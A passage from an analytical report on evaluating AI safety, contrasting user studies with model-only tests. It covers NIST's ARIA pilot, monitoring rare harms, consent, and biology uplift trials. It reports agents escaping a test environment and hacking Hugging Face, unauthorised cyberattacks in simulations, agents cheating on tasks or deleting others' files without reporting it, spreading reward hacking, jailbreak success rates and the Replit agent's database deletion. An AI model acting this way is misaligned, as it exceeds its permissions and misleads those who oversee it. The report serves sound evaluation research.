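The first stages can catch frequent errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance among the first 500. Seeing none in 500 patients would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but the same schedule would be much too short for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

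The numbers are also reliable only if the physician would notice an error. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands placed among their ordinary approval prompts. Physicians reviewing prescriptions are better trained and have more at stake, but 100 approvals in a row are weak evidence unless someone checks how carefully the physician reviewed them. The test could check this by including a few fictional patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions and counting how many of those prescriptions the physician rejects.

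Reviewing a prescription also doesn't show what happened to the patient, who might have a bad reaction a week later. A staged release therefore needs follow-up with patients and rules for returning to an earlier stage. For example, a serious error could bring back the requirement for approval in advance, and a new model could restart the count.

### A common format for testing with people

Trials and clinic studies produce detailed evidence about one product, but their results are hard to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to build a common format through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks an application's claimed capabilities with fixed prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing,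 people use it as they might in ordinary life.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

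The meal planner was tested differently at each level. In model testing, it received eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests to make the food suitable for someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get it to recommend ingredients that the user couldn't eat. Field testers planned a meal around their own needs or preferences, sent as many messages as they liked, and then said how helpful and accurate the answers were and how likely they were to cook the meal.

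Annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published these examples:

| | Travel planner (A) | TV spoilers (B) | Meal planner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
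| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns cover different applications and tasks, so the meal planner's 6.30 doesn't mean it is riskier than the travel planner. Comparisons within a column are more useful. Fixed prompts gave the lowest score for A and B but by far the highest for C, probably because the meal prompts focused on allergies and other restrictions, while many field testers may have asked for something easier. A model-only test can therefore overstate the risk of ordinary use as well as understate it.

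In each column, the overall score is the highest of the three above it. This is cautious, because a good result at one level can't cancel a bad one at another. But it also means that ordinary users' experience had no effect on the overall score for the meal planner.

A field-testing score doesn't necessarily measure harm, either. The testers' answers about the television application produced a fairly high score of 5.00 because they gave it middling ratings for being helpful, complete and satisfying. Its risk score for revealing spoilers was 0, but it may have avoided spoilers by saying very little. NIST reasonably treats withholding permitted information as a failure too, but anyone using the score to judge safety needs to know which kind of failure produced it.

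The pilot report gives no margins of error for these scores, and NIST lists measuring uncertainty as future work. In 111 of 964 initial annotations, annotators could not tell whether the application had broken its rules. The field testers reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they cooked the meal. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so none of these applications passed or failed.

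NIST's draft guidelines for automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), released on 30 January 2026, cover only tests like ARIA's first level. They advise evaluators on choosing and running benchmarks, and on analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. NIST also asked for comments on when they are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. An evaluator could follow the guidelines fully and still not know whether people would use the advice chatbot safely.

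Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still referred readers to the initial draft in its July guidance on best practices for automated evaluations. That guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is where most of the problems with the ChatGPT Health figure arose.

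NIST has since moved towards other kinds of test. In August, it proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. On 24 November, it released a draft on measuring "uplift", which evaluators generally use to mean how much a system improves what people can do. Comments are open until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Measuring uplift directly means comparing people who have the system with people who don't, so these guidelines could end up closer than the benchmark guidelines to the trial described above.

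### Looking for rare harms after release

A service with 100,000 conversations a day would reach 30,000 in about seven hours. If the advice chatbot caused serious harm once in 10,000 conversations, it would do so about ten times a day, but those ten cases would be hard to find.

Reading conversations at random is a slow way to find harmful ones. A team that read 300 a day would come across one about every 33 days, and might not recognise it, because a transcript usually ends before the outcome is known. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes the general problem that monitoring a system in use is limited when there is no known right answer to compare its output with.

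A faster method is for the health service to look for people who went to hospital within two days of the chatbot advising them to stay at home, then read those conversations. This would find many of the worst failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting the people who received the same advice and were fine. Some of the people who went to hospital would have become ill whatever the chatbot advised. To estimate how many cases the chatbot caused, the health service could introduce it in a few regions at a time, in random order, and compare regions that had it with those that did not have it yet.

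Random samples are still useful for estimating how common ordinary mistakes are. The health service could contact some users a week later to ask what they did, although people who came to serious harm may be the least likely to reply. Complaints and incident reports are quicker to collect but even less complete. If people reported one harm in 20, ten harms a day would lead to about one report every two days. That would be enough to start an investigation but badly understate the problem.

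The health service also shouldn't expect users to become suitably wary through experience. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. A long run of good answers encourages more reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to reverse it. They present this as a concept, not a measured effect, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses, someone who used the chatbot once a week for 20 years would have about a 10% chance of encountering it.

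Methods for monitoring AI in use are still immature. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six types. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and human-factors monitoring covers its quality and transparency for its users. The other four cover reliable service, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring.

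### Consent and access to the data

The patients who used AMIE gave written consent, and a hospital ethics committee approved the study beforehand. Recruiters told patients that refusing would not affect their care. The clinic paid them $25 at first, then raised the payment to $50 because recruitment was slow. Few people would accept a serious risk for that much money. However, patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that being watched probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

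Participants behave more naturally when they don't know what researchers are measuring, but the researchers then have to make sure that the test can't cause harm. In Anthropic's approval experiment, for example, the dangerous commands could never run. Researchers could plant bad advice in a trial with written cases, as long as they explained it afterwards, but it would be unethical to plant it in conversations with patients who have real symptoms.

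After release, most people who use the advice chatbot will not think of themselves as research participants. The health service could ask them for separate permissions to read their conversations, contact them later and look at their medical records. It should give the same advice to people who refuse all three. People who agree may differ from those who don't, so the service should at least compare the two groups' ages and the kinds of problem they ask about. Some users will also describe the symptoms of a child or partner who may not have agreed to any of this.

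In the AMIE study, the hospital kept the transcripts, and a staff member removed identifying details by hand. A second person checked the result before the hospital sent anything to Google. Even so, fewer than half of patients felt the system would keep their information confidential. Manual checking is practical for 100 conversations but not for 100,000 a day, so a large service would have to rely on software, which will sometimes miss a name or a rare diagnosis that identifies someone.

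The evidence is also likely to be spread across several organisations. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) note that each company in an AI supply chain usually sees only the part it manages. They imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a third component writes a sympathetic reply. The employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, but anyone who examined only the reply would find nothing wrong.

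The company that supplies the advice chatbot's model may never learn what happened to a patient, and the hospital that treats the patient may not know that a chatbot was involved. Outside researchers may not have access to the company's records or the hospital's. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring.

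The health service can deal with this more easily than most, because it can write access into its contract before the chatbot goes live. It could require the developer to record the model version and instructions behind each answer, and to report any change to either in advance. An independent team could then match conversations to hospital records on the health service's computers, so the developer would receive the errors it had to fix but not the patients' medical histories. If the health service waited until after the first serious incident, the developer might already have deleted the conversations or replaced the model that produced them.

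## Which safety questions can be answered without studying users?

Evaluators don't need to study users to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, or whether an agent breaks rules when it works alone, because neither answer depends on how a person reads the output. Model-only tests are fast and cheap, and evaluators can repeat them for every new model. But these tests are much less informative about how much harm a particular group of people could do, or suffer, with the model's help.

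### Harm without a confused user

Testing a model without users can reveal a danger before anyone is exposed to it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in an environment simulated by other language models. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

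Such behaviour has also caused real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Better-informed users would not have prevented this, because no user had misunderstood anything.

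Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Its results for 20 models include:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
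| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The person who gave the instruction would have seen only that there was more space. A company choosing between these agents has good reason to care about the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and it can find that difference without a user study.

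The average hides some important differences. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not giving it that kind of task, but the second model could cheat in any scenario. The score also weights every scenario equally, however much damage the cheating would do.

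Evaluators can count only the cheating they detect. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. Undetected cheating can also distort the results of other tests that involve only the model. NIST has found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they weren't supposed to have, which makes them look more capable than they are.

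An agent's setting can matter even when no people are involved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses many agents together, but evaluators can test the whole team without recruiting anyone.

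### Does ability set a limit on harm?

A test of a model's ability to do something dangerous can set an upper limit on the harm only if the harm depends on that ability and the testers try as hard to bring it out as the most capable user would. If the model still can't do it, it seems that no user could get it to.

Many harms come from a lack of ability. A medical chatbot with less medical knowledge is more likely to send someone home with a bleed on the brain. Ability is also a poor predictor of what an agent will do. In phone tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and an agent called MobileAgent 3.5 had similar success rates on ordinary tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%. But at risky moments, Claude took the unsafe action 7.9% of the time and MobileAgent 34.8%.

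The case for testing without studying users is stronger for deliberate misuse. Testers can turn off a model's safeguards, give it good tools and let it try many times. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left any way in. AISI disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. The test is therefore a better guide to what someone could do after getting past the safeguards than to what an ordinary customer would experience.

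Even a test like this can underestimate the risk from a persistent user. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.9% chance of breaking its safeguards. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 of them would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who keeps repeating a bad idea may never succeed, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure. Still, the success rate for one attempt isn't an upper limit on the chance that someone who can make 100 attempts will succeed.

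Attackers seem to vary a great deal in skill and effort. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break models' safeguards. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, but they did so an average of 133 times each. The figures don't show how much of this was due to skill and how much to time spent trying. Either way, an average user would be a poor model of the attacker a developer needs to worry about.

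People can also combine a model's knowledge with their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult questions, with several AI models to consult. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the higher score isn't strong evidence that people added to what the models could do alone. On most of the other benchmarks with results for both, the best model alone outscored the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, for example, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

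Tests of a model's abilities can overestimate what a novice will achieve with it and underestimate what an expert will. To find out how much the model helps a particular group, researchers have to run a trial with that group.

### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that modelled parts of the work needed to produce a virus, without being taught how to do them. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran without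 the usual safety filters. The people who scored the results did not know which group a participant belonged to.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the much lower success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

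The AI group got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step. The same people passed through one step after another, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the trial can't rule out that it had no effect.

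Results from model-only tests had been much more worrying. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark of practical virology problems. Their own study found that novices also benefited greatly from AI when the work was done on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.4. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned.

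Both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the larger benefit on the computer tasks. The benefit in the laboratory was probably smaller partly because the work requires manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices may also have trouble asking the right questions and noticing wrong answers, as members of the public did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

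The models were also at fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and participants' notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some participants who seemed to lack practical skill had started from a plan that could not work. The 2026 models that the researchers tested no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

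### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial tested novices, and its result does not carry over to people who know more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to work faster and get help solving problems. Experts are also better at recognising bad advice, so the same model's mistakes may hinder them less than they hinder novices.

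Even an equal relative benefit would add more to an expert's chance of success than to a novice's. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely for everyone. A novice's chance might rise from 5% to 7%, a gain of two percentage points, while an expert's might rise from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20. There are far fewer experts than novices, so the overall risk also depends on how many people in each group would want to cause harm, which neither a benchmark nor a trial can measure.

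Treating inexperience as a lasting protection would also be risky. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on this protection. The trial gave people eight weeks, but someone determined could take longer, practise between sessions or find a teacher. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

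The trial is still useful. Before it, someone could have concluded from the virology benchmark that a chatbot would turn a novice into a competent virologist within weeks, but mid-2025 models did not do that in the trial.

### Are user studies out of date when they appear?

Critics of user studies have a good argument that the results lag behind new models. The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and participants could use it for the last two weeks. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended, and by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's tracker, by contrast, launched with results for models dated only two weeks earlier.

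How much this matters depends on whether a finding is about the model or about people. The 5.2% success rate applies to the particular models and participants studied, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting what GPT-6.2 Astra would do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as evidence about "a specific configuration" and stating which people, tasks, setting and AI system the findings cover. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. In the laboratory trial, the researchers let the version change, which made the trial more like real life, where people switch to the newest model, but made the result harder to attribute to any one model.

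Findings about people should last longer, because a new model doesn't change people's attention spans. Untrained users leave out important details, and operators get worse at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge described the second problem in 1983, and Anthropic's testers still had it in 2026.

A newer model can change how much harm a human weakness causes. A novice may write the same vague question in 2026 as in 2025, but the newer model may infer what they need. An evaluator can therefore use an old user study to predict which mistakes to expect, but not how often they will still lead to harm.

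Rodriguez and colleagues' work suggests a cheaper way to update a trial. Evaluators can give a new model the questions that real participants asked an old one and compare the answers. This needs no new participants, but it works best for the first few messages, because a real person would have responded differently to a better answer. If the new answers are much better or much worse, evaluators should repeat the trial, perhaps on a smaller scale. If they are about the same, the old result is probably still a fair guide.

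### Who should answer for what?

An emphasis on context can give developers an excuse. When a patient misreads a chatbot's advice or a hospital trains its staff badly, the developer can say nothing was wrong with the model. Developers, for their part, worry that people will hold them responsible for uses they could not have foreseen, such as turning an ordinary email into a phishing attack.

Both worries are reasonable, and the formula from Vishwarupe and colleagues, B = f(M, S, C), suggests a way to deal with them. Whoever controls a term should test it and answer for it. The model developer would answer for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as cheating. The company that builds the product would answer for its instructions, tools, permissions and screens. The hospital, bank or employer that deploys it would answer for who uses it, how they are trained and what happens when something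 goes wrong. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and ChatGPT, would answer for the first two terms. This proposal covers who should do the testing, and courts may divide legal liability differently.

Responsibility for one accident doesn't have to add up to 100%. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the model ignored a clear instruction, and the product gave it access to live data. Fixing either problem would have saved the data, so neither the model's developer nor Replit could excuse itself by blaming the other. By giving that instruction, Lemkin did about as much as anyone could expect of a user.

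Users should be responsible for what they intend and for risks they could reasonably have understood. They shouldn't have to make up for a design that most people can't use safely. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, so the fault was in relying on the prompt. Carelessness would have been a plausible explanation if only one in 50 had approved it. A company that has tested its product with users can't claim that a common mistake was unforeseeable, and skipping the tests shouldn't give a company that excuse.

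A developer may not predict a strange new use before release, but after several reports of the same harm it can no longer call the use unexpected. It therefore needs a way to receive those reports, and deployers need to send them. The developer also needs to tell deployers which tests it ran, on which version, and whether the safeguards were on. Without that information, a hospital, for example, can't plan its supervision properly.

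Downloadable models are a harder case because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and build a different product. After release, the developer no longer controls the model's scaffolding or context and usually can't withdraw it. The developer should therefore decide whether to release the model based on what it can do without safeguards.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want evaluators to label each claim with the level its evidence comes from: the model, its responses, its interactions with people or its deployment. The table applies this idea to some common safety claims and lists the minimum evidence needed to support each one.

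| Claim | Least evidence needed | Are users needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a particular dangerous thing | One success that experts have checked, in a secure test | No |
| The model can't do it | Many failed attempts by skilled testers with good tools and the safeguards off | No ordinary users, but expert testers |
| The agent rarely cheats | Repeated runs on varied tasks, with checks for hidden cheating, in the same team of agents as the product | No |
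| The safeguards resist determined attackers | Many attempts by skilled people who can adapt their methods | Yes, as attackers |
| The model gives novices little dangerous help | A randomised trial large enough to detect a worrying benefit, with current models | Yes, novices |
| The model gives experts little dangerous help | The same kind of trial with experts | Yes, experts |
| People make better decisions with the product | A randomised comparison with what they would otherwise use | Yes, typical users |
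| Human review catches the system's mistakes | A count of how many known mistakes reviewers catch during normal work | Yes, the actual reviewers |
| Regular use does not make people dependent | A trial lasting months, with a comparison group and questions about the rest of their lives | Yes, over time |
| Serious harm is rare in a particular deployment | Monitored use on a large scale, with records of what happened to people afterwards | Yes, in the real setting |
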